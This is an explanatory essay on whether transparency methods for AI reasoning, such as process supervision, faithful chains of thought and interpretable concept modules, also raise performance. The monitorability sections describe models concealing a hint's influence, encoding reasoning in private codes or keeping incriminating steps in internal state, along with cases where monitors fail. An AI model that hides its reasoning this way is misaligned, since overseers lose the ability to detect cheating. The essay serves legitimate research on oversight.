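# Why making AI models more transparent sometimes also makes them more capable

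## What counts as transparency, and what counts as a gain

The transparency of an AI model is how well people, or the tools they build, can determine from its reasoning or internal workings why it did what it did. Developers want it mainly for safety, since someone who can follow a model's reasoning may spot an error or an attempt to cheat before it does damage. Several methods that hold a model to reasoning people can check have also come with higher scores. This is surprising because researchers have usually expected safety methods to reduce performance, and restricting how a model reasons seems like an obvious way to do that.

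In the best-known case, from May 2023, OpenAI researchers compared two ways of training a model to grade solutions to math problems. Process supervision gave the model feedback on every step of a solution, while outcome supervision gave it feedback only on the final result. The grader trained with process supervision picked out correct solutions more often. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), Karl Cobbe and colleagues wrote that process supervision incurs "a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain".

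An alignment tax is the performance that a developer loses by using a safer method. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a general test before safety training minus its score after. The tax is 4 points if the score drops from 70 to 66, and −3 points, which is a gain, if the score rises from 70 to 73. The size of the tax matters because companies compete on performance, and OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) warned that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption".

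Negative alignment taxes were reported before 2023. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested models of several sizes with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. On one evaluation, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. But such a prompt does little to show how a model reached its answer, whereas the 2023 claim was about the reasoning itself.

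### How a model learns to reason

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In post-training, they prepare the model for use, partly by giving it further examples to imitate and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the developers' software rewards some and penalises others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

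Much of that extra computation goes into a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The same report gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system that answered straight away said "sugar cube" and then explained why each clue fitted. A system with a chain of thought listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, ruled out the pencil and the candle because being up high or getting drowned had little to do with them, and answered "coffee bean". Writing this text helped the system reach its answer and also gave people something to read.

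Developers can train this kind of reasoning without showing the model how to reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, summarizes it as "check the destination, skip the path". *ReSyn* (2026) describes one round of it. The model receives a question and writes several solutions, say eight. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If three solutions are right, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make solutions like those three more likely and solutions like the other five less likely. This is pure outcome supervision, so a solution that reaches the right answer through two cancelling errors earns the same reward as a sound one, and a solution that goes wrong only in its last line earns nothing.

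A program can check a final number, but checking whether a step in an argument is sound is too hard for a simple program, so developers train a reward model, which scores another model's output. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained two types in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper behind OpenAI's announcement. Their outcome reward model estimates the probability that a whole solution is correct. Their process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Three steps at 0.95 give a score of about 0.86. If one step drops to 0.5, the score falls to about 0.45, and a reader can see from the step scores which step lowered it.

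The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which means generating N answers, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model that writes the answers. If that model solves a certain problem one time in ten, 100 attempts will almost certainly include a right answer, so success depends on whether the reward model gives a right answer the highest score.

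Best-of-N also gives a way to measure an alignment tax in computing power. Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI work, proposed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the tax is 100% if a safer model must always write two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart. But extra computation can also hide a tax from anyone who looks only at the final score.

### Three families of intervention

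The first family of methods, which includes process supervision, gives feedback on reasoning steps. The second rewards explanations for being faithful, meaning that they match what actually produced the answer. Two unrelated methods from February 2026 are both called FaithRL. *FaithRL* (2026) limits positive training updates to the steps it classes as faithful and concentrates penalties on the others. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses a detector to check the chain of thought sentence by sentence. When the detector finds an unfaithful sentence, the software cuts the text there and has the model continue from the part that was still sound.

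The word "faithful" can be misleading in this literature. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over supplied documents, uses it to mean that a reasoning step is true to the documents. A model could meet that standard at every step without having used those steps to reach its answer.

The third family consists of architectures designed to be interpretable. A typical component is a concept module, a layer that makes the model base its predictions on named concepts that people can understand. A model for grading knee X-rays might have to score "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space" first and then compute its grade from those scores alone. A doctor could look at the scores, overrule one, and see how the grade changes.

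### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Methods in these families can improve different things. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow and check a piece of reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is faithful. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheats, from what the observer can see of it.

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note saying that a Stanford professor favours answer D, and the model picks D because of the note. If the model writes a clear English derivation of D that never mentions the professor, the text is legible but unfaithful, and a monitor reading it will find no sign of the note's influence. If the model instead writes in French that it is trusting the professor, the explanation is faithful but illegible to a reader without French, and a monitor will catch the influence only if it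 can read French. The hint and the use of French both come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, which treats monitorability as a joint property of the model and its monitor.

Legibility is the easiest of the three to score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate it from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score a 4. The five models tested all averaged above 97% of the maximum, but more recent reasoning is not always so readable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed plain-language translations beside the agents' own words.

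Researchers can't measure faithfulness directly because they can't yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. They rely instead on behavioural tests, which Davies and Bearman match to three ways of being unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, so testers plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. The text may give the model room to compute without describing the computation, so testers alter the text and check whether performance drops, as it should if the model relies on what the text says. Or the exact wording may carry a hidden code, in which case paraphrasing the text will lower the model's score.

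Another proxy is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If the observer is right 60% of the time without the chain of thought and 76% with it, the explanation has added 16 of a possible 40 percentage points, for a score of 0.4. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, applied this measure to models they had trained to reason more briefly. Faithfulness measured this way fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but monitors reading the chains of thought still mostly detected outside influences on the answers. Faithfulness and monitorability can therefore change separately in the same model. Much of the fall in faithfulness came from models giving different answers to the same question on different tries, which no explanation could have made up for.

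Monitoring can also fail because the monitor judges poorly. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade security analyses by a smaller open model. The jury was given the code, the full reasoning and the reference answer, but its grade matched the human one in only 42% of cases, compared with 53% if it had called every analysis correct.

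Accuracy of that kind is a poor yardstick for comparing models. If a model cheats in 5 cases out of 100, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate. Guan and colleagues therefore use a score called g-mean², the true positive rate times the true negative rate:

g-mean² = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of good cases passed)

A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating attempts and passes 90 of 100 honest attempts scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Unlike accuracy, the score does not change merely because one model cheats more often than another.

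Some models would have picked the hinted answer even without the hint, which complicates tests that use planted hints. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of every 85 such answers, or 71%, and a monitor that flags that share gets the full true-positive score. This scoring is lenient, because in their example the hint is actually behind 94% of those answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced ones and still get the full score.

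### When a gain is a gain

A method counts as a case of transparency improving capability only if it raises both transparency and task performance relative to a matched control. The control is a model with the same data, labels, compute and tuning, but without the transparency intervention.

Naming a reward after faithfulness does not satisfy the first condition. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a reward for faithful reasoning barely changed any measure of faithfulness. One likely reason is that the model could earn the reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning text, whatever the text said. Results also varied more between three training runs with the same accuracy reward but different random seeds than between types of reward. A comparison with only one run on each side can therefore show a gain by chance.

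A claimed gain from transparency needs a matched control, because the gain may come from the extra training data instead. Suppose a model scores 60 on a mathematics test, and a team raises its score to 66 by training it on 10,000 new problems with feedback on its reasoning steps. Compared with the original model, the alignment tax is 60 − 66 = −6, and the team reports a gain from transparency. Someone else then trains a second copy of the original on the same problems, with the same compute and tuning, but with feedback only on final answers. This copy scores 70, so the tax compared with the matched control is 70 − 66 = 4. Training on the new problems added ten points with answer feedback and six with step feedback.

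Real comparisons often have this flaw. Lightman and colleagues warned that the training sets in their large experiment were not directly comparable, and ran a smaller experiment in which only the supervision differed. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, compares each model with its own unaligned counterpart, so that a weakness the model already had in some language is not blamed on safety training.

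However, matching has a limit, which causes much of the disagreement. Feedback on steps includes where a solution first goes wrong, and feedback on answers doesn't. Researchers disagree about whether that extra information is part of the transparency or simply better data that a fair control should also receive.

There are three broad views of how transparency relates to capability. The first is that transparency itself improves performance, because reasoning that people can follow and check tends to be better reasoning. The second is that the gain comes from something developers supply along with the transparency, such as richer labels, more data or more computation. The third is that transparency generally reduces capability, and the reported gains are exceptions.

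## The view that transparent reasoning is better reasoning

If transparency itself improves performance, anything that makes reasoning easier to follow should also make it work better. Writing the steps down is the best candidate for doing both, because of how language models compute.

### Writing as extra computation

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one new token. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a model with 50 layers gets 50 successive rounds of work per pass. A longer prompt gives every layer more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add rounds. To do more successive rounds, the model has to write an intermediate result as a token and read it back in on the next pass.

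Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. The answer depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can handle |
| About log n | At most the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory |
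| About n | Any task that requires tracking one of a fixed number of states through a sequence |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² | Exactly P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row follows from a pair of bounds. A transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t steps. A Turing machine can reproduce anything a transformer does with t written steps in roughly t² + n² steps. The gap between no written steps and about n of them depends on a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The positive results assume idealised versions of some components and the right weights, which training may not find. Transformers can imitate any Turing machine if the chain of thought has no length limit, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

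*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the limit on a problem equivalent to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler text, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, which is what guessing would give. Models that had never used a chain of thought could follow only about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain of thought lowered larger open models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points. Some of that drop may be due to training, since a model trained to answer directly might do better without a chain.

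*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a task needs more sequential steps than one pass through the model allows, some of the reasoning has to go through the text, where a monitor can read it. The most severe harms probably require long planning, so a model would have to do part of that planning in writing. The paper distinguishes this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, which a model might lose on tasks it can do without writing.

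Korbak and colleagues' conclusion also depends on people being able to understand the text, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. For this, they rely on the observation that models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. They accept that a model could give its tokens private meanings, or write down harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in its internal state.

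A private code would supply just as much extra computation as plain English. He and colleagues point out that none of their theorems require the chain to be faithful or readable. The serial-computation argument therefore shows that writing helps, but it shows only that transparency need not hurt, since a model that has to write anyway may lose nothing by writing legibly.

He et al. argue that a reward model which reads a solution in a single pass can check a step only if the step follows from a few earlier ones by a short computation. A running total meets this condition, but a jump from the question straight to a hard conclusion doesn't. Small steps are therefore easier for a model to take and for a grader to check. This is probably the best reason to think that capability and transparency share a cause, although it applies to the size of the steps and not to the language in which the model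 writes them.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A second argument concerns what training rewards. Suppose a museum opens from 3 to 20 May, including both dates, but closes from 9 to 12 May. On how many days can people visit? There are 18 days in the full period and 4 in the closure, so the answer is 14. A model that forgets to count the first day of a period would write:

- 20 − 3 = 17 days in the full period
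- 12 − 9 = 3 days of closure
- 17 − 3 = 14 days open

Both counts are one too low, and the errors cancel, so outcome supervision strengthens the habit that caused them. The next problem is to count the days a museum is open from 3 to 20 June, with no closure. The model answers 17 when the right answer is 18, because this time no second error cancels the first. A grader reading the steps would have caught the mistake in the first line of the first problem.

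*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, says that a model can get the right answer through "flawed logic or fortunate errors". *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such solutions into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as when a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and gets 1/4. Another is testing a rule on a few numbers and declaring it true for all of them.

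To see how common this was in the leading models of 2025, Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions that their own small model had only ever answered correctly through unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them through unsound reasoning, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, answered 25 correctly, 12 of them through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower.

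The paper is named after one type of flaw, the "Miracle Step", where the right answer appears with nothing leading up to it. The researchers made their model answer immediately, without reasoning, and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This suggests that the model often remembered the answer from pre-training, though the evidence is only a correlation.

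Mang and colleagues then trained one copy of the model with a reward for correct answers and another with a reward from 0 to 10 for how well its solution met a checklist for that problem. With 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the model rewarded for answers produced at least one correct and sound solution for 26.7% of the problems, compared with 62.6% for the checklist model. Miracle Steps fell by 71%. The checklist model also did better on the ordinary measure, which counts any right answer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote the checklists and supplied the scores used to train the reward model. Some of the gain may therefore come from Gemini's mathematical ability, and the researchers did not run the comparison that would separate its contribution from the effect of grading the reasoning.

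Proofs often have no final answer to check, so DeepSeek trained a verifier to find flaws in proofs and score them, then rewarded another model for writing proofs that scored well. With heavy computation at the time of use, the resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. Rewarding sound reasoning is therefore compatible with very high performance, but there was no matched control to show how much of the performance came from the reward.

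The verifier had a version of the same fault. It could earn full reward for giving a bad proof the right low score even if it invented the flaws it cited. Shao and colleagues added a second grader to check whether the flaws existed, and the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by that grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. In this case, better explanations did not change how accurately the verifier scored proofs.

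Of the arguments for this view, the one from process supervision gives the most direct reason to expect transparency to help. A grader can penalise a bad step only if it can see the step. OpenAI also expected process supervision to make reasoning more interpretable, because it rewards a process that people have approved. The argument assumes that the written steps produced the answer. If a model remembers the answer instead, penalising a poor derivation may teach it to write a more convincing one.

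### Many models that are almost equally good

Work on smaller models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or criminal records, offers a different argument. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a "myth" that models must be less accurate to be interpretable. On many such problems, Rudin wrote, a short list of rules predicts about as well as a large neural network.

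The explanation involves the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The set contains every model whose error is within a small margin, θ, of the best model's error:

Rashomon set = all models f for which error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and θ is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong at most 31% of the time. The larger the set, the more likely it is to include a model that people can understand.

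*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) calculates how likely the Rashomon set is to contain a simple model. Suppose 1% of 100,000 possible models are in the set. If 526 of the 100,000 are simple, and they are scattered at random, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one of them is in the set. If only 0.1% of all models are in the set, about 5,156 simple models are needed for similar confidence. Real simple models aren't a random sample, so these figures are only an illustration. But the paper also reports that in each of 52 real data sets, allowing more complex models lowered the error of the best one at first, and then the error levelled off.

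Noise in the data helps to explain why. Whether someone reoffends within two years of leaving prison depends partly on chance, such as whether a job comes up. A complex model can fit these chance events in its training data and then predict badly for new people. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how an analyst who tests the model on fresh data notices the problem and switches to a simpler type of model. A larger share of the models of that type perform nearly as well as the best one, so the analyst may find an even simpler model among them.

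This argument is weaker for language models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, classed vision and language as non-noisy problems, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. She acknowledged that very complex neural networks dominate there. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, tried building interpretability into the training of language models. They reported that this slightly reduced performance, and that the reduction did not grow as they increased computing power.

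Even for noisy data, the Rashomon argument shows only that transparency need not reduce accuracy. By definition, a model in the Rashomon set is almost as accurate on the training data as the best model, and never more accurate. A simple model can be more accurate than a complex one on new data because it fits fewer chance patterns in the training data, but this would help even if nobody looked inside the model.

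### Repairing what people can see

Transparency can also help indirectly, by showing people what to fix. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But power engineers could understand the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions. These changes improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were simple.

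A matched control would miss this gain because it holds the data fixed, and transparency helped here by leading people to change the data. A fairer test would give two teams the same time and experts but let only one team see inside its model.

Experts can also overrule a concept module while the model is in use. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a knee X-ray model that performed significantly better after such corrections. But part of that improvement came from the experts' own knowledge, and they might also have improved an opaque model by correcting its final grades.

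Being able to see a fault in a model isn't always enough to fix it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) compared four ways of using a language model's internal workings to correct its errors in a safety-critical task, and none worked, even though the model's internal representations were nearly perfect. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) presents a more hopeful view of such repairs, but notes that alignment work still relies on fine-tuning and careful choice of data rather than on an understanding of the model. So the evidence that transparency helps engineers is good for small models with readable parts, but much weaker for large language models.

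### The case for a negative alignment tax

A 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong based a strategy on ideas like these. It argued that the pressure to build more capable AI is too strong to resist, so the most promising safety methods are those that also make AI more capable. Ideally, a method would remove the risk of catastrophe and improve performance so much that every competitor would have to use it.

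The essay's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's outputs determine the rewards. The essay pointed out that GPT-4 was both safer and far more useful after this training than before it. It also cited OpenAI's o1 models as evidence that rewarding each step of a chain of thought improves capability and safety together.

Commenters questioned both examples. One noted that OpenAI had not said in its public documents whether it used process supervision to train o1. Another said that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 both to answer questions, which made it more useful, and to refuse dangerous requests, which may have made it slightly less useful. Comparing the finished model with the raw one shows only the combined effect, which can hide a loss of usefulness from the refusal training. A reader of OpenAI's 2023 announcement on process supervision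 had similarly objected that the experiments measured capability and supported the safety claim only by analogy.

A further objection was that the same technique can serve both performance and safety. An agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it will probably perform better. Checking whether the action is also ethical takes a little more time than checking only whether it will work. On this reasoning, the technique improves performance, but using it safely still carries a small tax. The paper accepted that calling a whole technique negatively taxed might be too simple.

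The most far-reaching reply was that people use "alignment tax" for at least three different quantities:

- how much harder it is to build the most easily reached safe AI with transformative power than the most easily reached dangerous one
- how much harder the AI that developers are likely to build becomes if it also has to be safe
- how much, on average, work on alignment takes away from the capability or usefulness of AI

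The tax that researchers measure with test scores is closest to the last of these, and it can be negative while the other two are positive. If feedback on reasoning steps raised every model's mathematics score, alignment work would be adding to capability. But a safe system would still be harder to build than a dangerous one if the easiest route to a very powerful system were to let it reason in an internal state that nobody can read. The essay agrees that such gains do not necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI.

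## The view that the gain comes from something else

Methods that make models more transparent often also involve more detailed labels, longer answers, outside software or limits on what the model can learn, and these could explain the gains instead. People who hold this view accept that many of the gains are real, though some come from weak baselines or leaked test questions. But they expect the same gains from a method that adds these things without the transparency.

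### More information in each label

Suppose a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer. An outcome label shows only that there is an error somewhere. If a grader also marks the first bad step, the label narrows ten possible places down to one. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. If the first error is equally likely to be in any of the ten steps, its position is worth

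log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits

This is an upper limit. If half of all first errors occur in step 1 and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine steps, the position carries only about 2.6 bits, because guessing "step 1" would already be right half the time.

The first error matters most because later steps tend to build on it. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined 601 solutions with wrong answers and found that early errors typically carried through to the end.

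An outcome label is worth at most 1 bit, which it reaches when half of the solutions are right. In that case, marking the first error in the wrong half brings the average to 1 + 0.5 × 3.3 ≈ 2.7 bits per solution. If the model already gets 90% of its answers right, marking errors adds only about 0.3 bits per solution. (Both figures assume that right answers come from sound steps.)

If this account is right, step labels should help most on long problems that the model often gets wrong. Their advantage should also shrink if the model trained on outcomes gets more labelled solutions, perhaps 2.7 times as many in the first case. That number is only a rough guide because some bits are more useful than others. For example, the position of an error shows what to change, while another outcome label may show only that one more problem was too hard.

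Researchers could separate the effect of information from the effect of transparency by locating errors without reading the steps. A program can cut a solution off after each step and have the model finish it eight times. If half of the attempts succeed from step 4 and none succeed from step 5, the error is probably in step 5. This takes 80 extra attempts for a ten-step solution, but it would work even if the model wrote its steps in a private code. If labeling errors this way helped a model with unreadable steps as much as one with readable steps, the information would explain the gain. Experiments on process supervision have generally used readable solutions in both groups they compare, so they don't show whether readability matters.

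### More computation

Writing a chain of thought also gives the model more forward passes before it answers. If this alone explains the gain, meaningless text of the same length should help just as much. Researchers test this with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which add computation but show no reasoning that a reader could check.

Early results went against the idea. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced a large model's reasoning with dots and found no benefit over answering immediately. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can benefit from dots. They trained a tiny model, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether any three numbers on a list added up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 qualifies because the first digits of its last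 three numbers add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2), and so do the second digits (0 + 3 + 7).

On lists of 12 numbers, the model was always right when it produced filler dots before answering. A model that answered immediately was right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing, even though it had trained five times as long. On a simpler task with pairs of numbers, accuracy was 78.7% with no text before the answer, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps. Filler therefore gave about 90% of the accuracy gain that written steps gave.

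But the model needed written steps to learn how to use the dots. Half of its training examples had dots, and the other half listed the sum of each pair of numbers. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. In eight of nine runs, examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't help either.

A filler dot carries no result for the next pass to use, so filler lets a model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence. This is why filler did not help in the rotation experiment by He and colleagues.

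More recent large models can use filler without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought. Filler raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Removing or rewording the prompt's explanation of the filler made almost no difference, so the gain probably didn't come from the prompt suggesting that the model should take more care.

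*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found larger gains in two open models. On systems of simple equations, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. The researchers then copied DeepSeek V3's internal state at the dots from one problem into another. The first problem's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th place among the model's candidate answers to the second, so the model was using the dots to work on the problem. Intermediate results appeared across the model's layers in the same order as in a single pass without dots. With written reasoning, each result instead appeared just before the model wrote it down.

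Extra computation may not explain every gain from filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models and found that filler improved results by up to 13 percentage points, although ordinary chains of thought did better. Some kinds of filler helped one model and harmed another. In one test, filler still improved multiplication when the researchers stopped the filler positions from drawing on the question. The model can't have been using those positions to work on the question, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing what the model attended to.

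If the gain comes from extra computation, a chain of thought should help mainly on tasks that need a lot of computation. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which analysed over 100 papers, found large benefits in mathematics and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, models were almost as accurate without a chain of thought unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. This pattern fits the computation explanation better than the view that reasoning in the open helps in general.

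### Training on the wrong reasoning

Researchers can also attach text that looks like reasoning to the wrong problem. If the meaning of the steps matters, this should remove the benefit.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through 30 × 30 mazes. One model trained on 500,000 mazes with their solutions. A second also saw a log of the squares that a standard search algorithm had considered while solving each maze. For a third, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze came with another maze's log. On new mazes, the model trained only on solutions found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the model trained with correct logs and 83.3% for the one trained with shuffled logs. The model trained with shuffled logs never wrote a valid log for the maze it was solving.

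When the researchers swapped only some of the logs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%. *Position* (2025), which discusses the same maze studies, suggests that models may benefit from a consistent pattern in the training data rather than from what the steps mean.

Results for a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters were different. On mazes like those in its training data, it was at least 98% accurate with any of the three kinds of training. On one unfamiliar type of maze, it scored 78.2% after training on solutions alone. Training with correct logs raised the score to 99.3%, but training with swapped logs did not help (76.6%).

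Some of the same researchers later ran a similar test on arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on computer-generated word problems in which some quantities depend on others. A program could check every step against the problem. They trained the models on problems with up to 15 operations and also tested them on longer ones.

| Training text | Mazes | Arithmetic, 15 operations | Arithmetic, 23 operations |
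|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 79.9% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| Steps from another problem | 83.3% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| Answers only | 10.0% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The models without correct steps did little better on the longer arithmetic problems than always answering zero, which would score about 15%. The results may differ from those on the mazes because the arithmetic problems require the model to compute one quantity before it can compute the next, and irrelevant text can't help with that.

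However, the steps can help even if people can't read all of them. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled roughly the first fifth of the text in each training solution, leaving the right names and numbers in a meaningless order. The resulting model scored 98.5% on problems with 15 operations and 60.1% on problems with 23, about the same as with clean text. When they scrambled 29% of the text, the score on the 15-operation problems fell to 74.9%, still three times the score without any steps. In these experiments, the steps had to contain material from the right problem, but a model could use some of that material in a form no reader could follow.

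### Outside tools

Transparent methods sometimes hand part of the work to other software. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a language model turns each question into a short program with comments in English. A solver, such as a Python interpreter, then runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful explanation of the answer because running it produced the answer, although nobody can see how the model came to write the program.

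With OpenAI's Codex model, this method beat an ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics, it raised accuracy from 63.3% to 72.3%. Lyu and colleagues described a "strong synergy" between faithfulness and accuracy. But if the solver caused the gain, removing it should hurt and removing the English comments should not. They tested both changes:

| Version | Mathematics | Dates | Robot planning | Family relationships |
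|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.3% | 81.6% | 89.3% | 58.9% |
| Without comments | 72.8% | 79.7% | 90.3% | 9.3% |
| Without solver | 21.5% | 57.9% | 90.3% | 40.9% |

In mathematics, the solver was essential to accuracy, while the comments made the program easier for people to follow but did not improve accuracy. The comments did improve accuracy on family relationships, where the model had to write in a notation made up for the task, which it was very unlikely to have seen in pre-training. Restoring one introductory comment raised accuracy from 9.3% to 39.6%, so the comments probably helped largely by reminding the model what to write.

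The test doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of transparency, because removing the solver also removes the guarantee of faithfulness. Without the solver, the model also has to write a program and then guess its output, which is probably why it scored 21.5%, far below the 63.3% for an ordinary chain of thought. A better control would be a model that reasons in ordinary text and can use a calculator.

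A solver should help most with calculation and least with recalling facts. On StrategyQA, which asks questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, the method scored 63.0%, against 72.5% for an ordinary chain of thought. Part of that loss came from errors in writing an unfamiliar programming language. Two other teams developed very similar methods at about the same time to improve performance, not interpretability. When Lyu and colleagues recreated those methods by leaving out the comments, accuracy was within two points of their own method on six of the ten benchmarks.

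### A useful constraint

The last candidate is regularization, which means restricting a model so that it fits fewer accidental patterns in its training data. A model's average squared error on new cases has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the model can't represent the true pattern. Variance is the error that comes from training on a particular sample of data. Noise is the error that comes from randomness no model can predict.

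A knee X-ray model that must base its grade on bone spurs and joint space is less likely to treat the brand of scanner as a sign of disease just because the sickest patients in the training data happened to be scanned on the same machine. This restriction lowers variance, but it adds bias if swelling also matters, because the model can't take swelling into account.

Suppose an opaque model has no bias and a variance of 400/n, where n is the number of training examples. The constrained model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 100/n. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, their errors are:

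| Training examples | Opaque model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 300 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 1.01 |

The benefit of the constraint is the difference between the two errors, 400/n − (1 + 100/n) = 300/n − 1. It shrinks as the data grows and becomes a loss above 300 examples. If the chosen concepts left out nothing important, the bias would be zero and the benefit would shrink towards zero without becoming a loss. Variance often falls in proportion to 1/n in simple statistical models, but it can be less predictable in large neural networks.

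Researchers could test this explanation by training both models on data sets of several sizes. They should also include a third model with an equally narrow layer whose units have no names or meanings. If that model does just as well, the gain comes from the constraint rather than the readable concepts. All three models should receive the concept labels in some form during training, since those labels are extra information.

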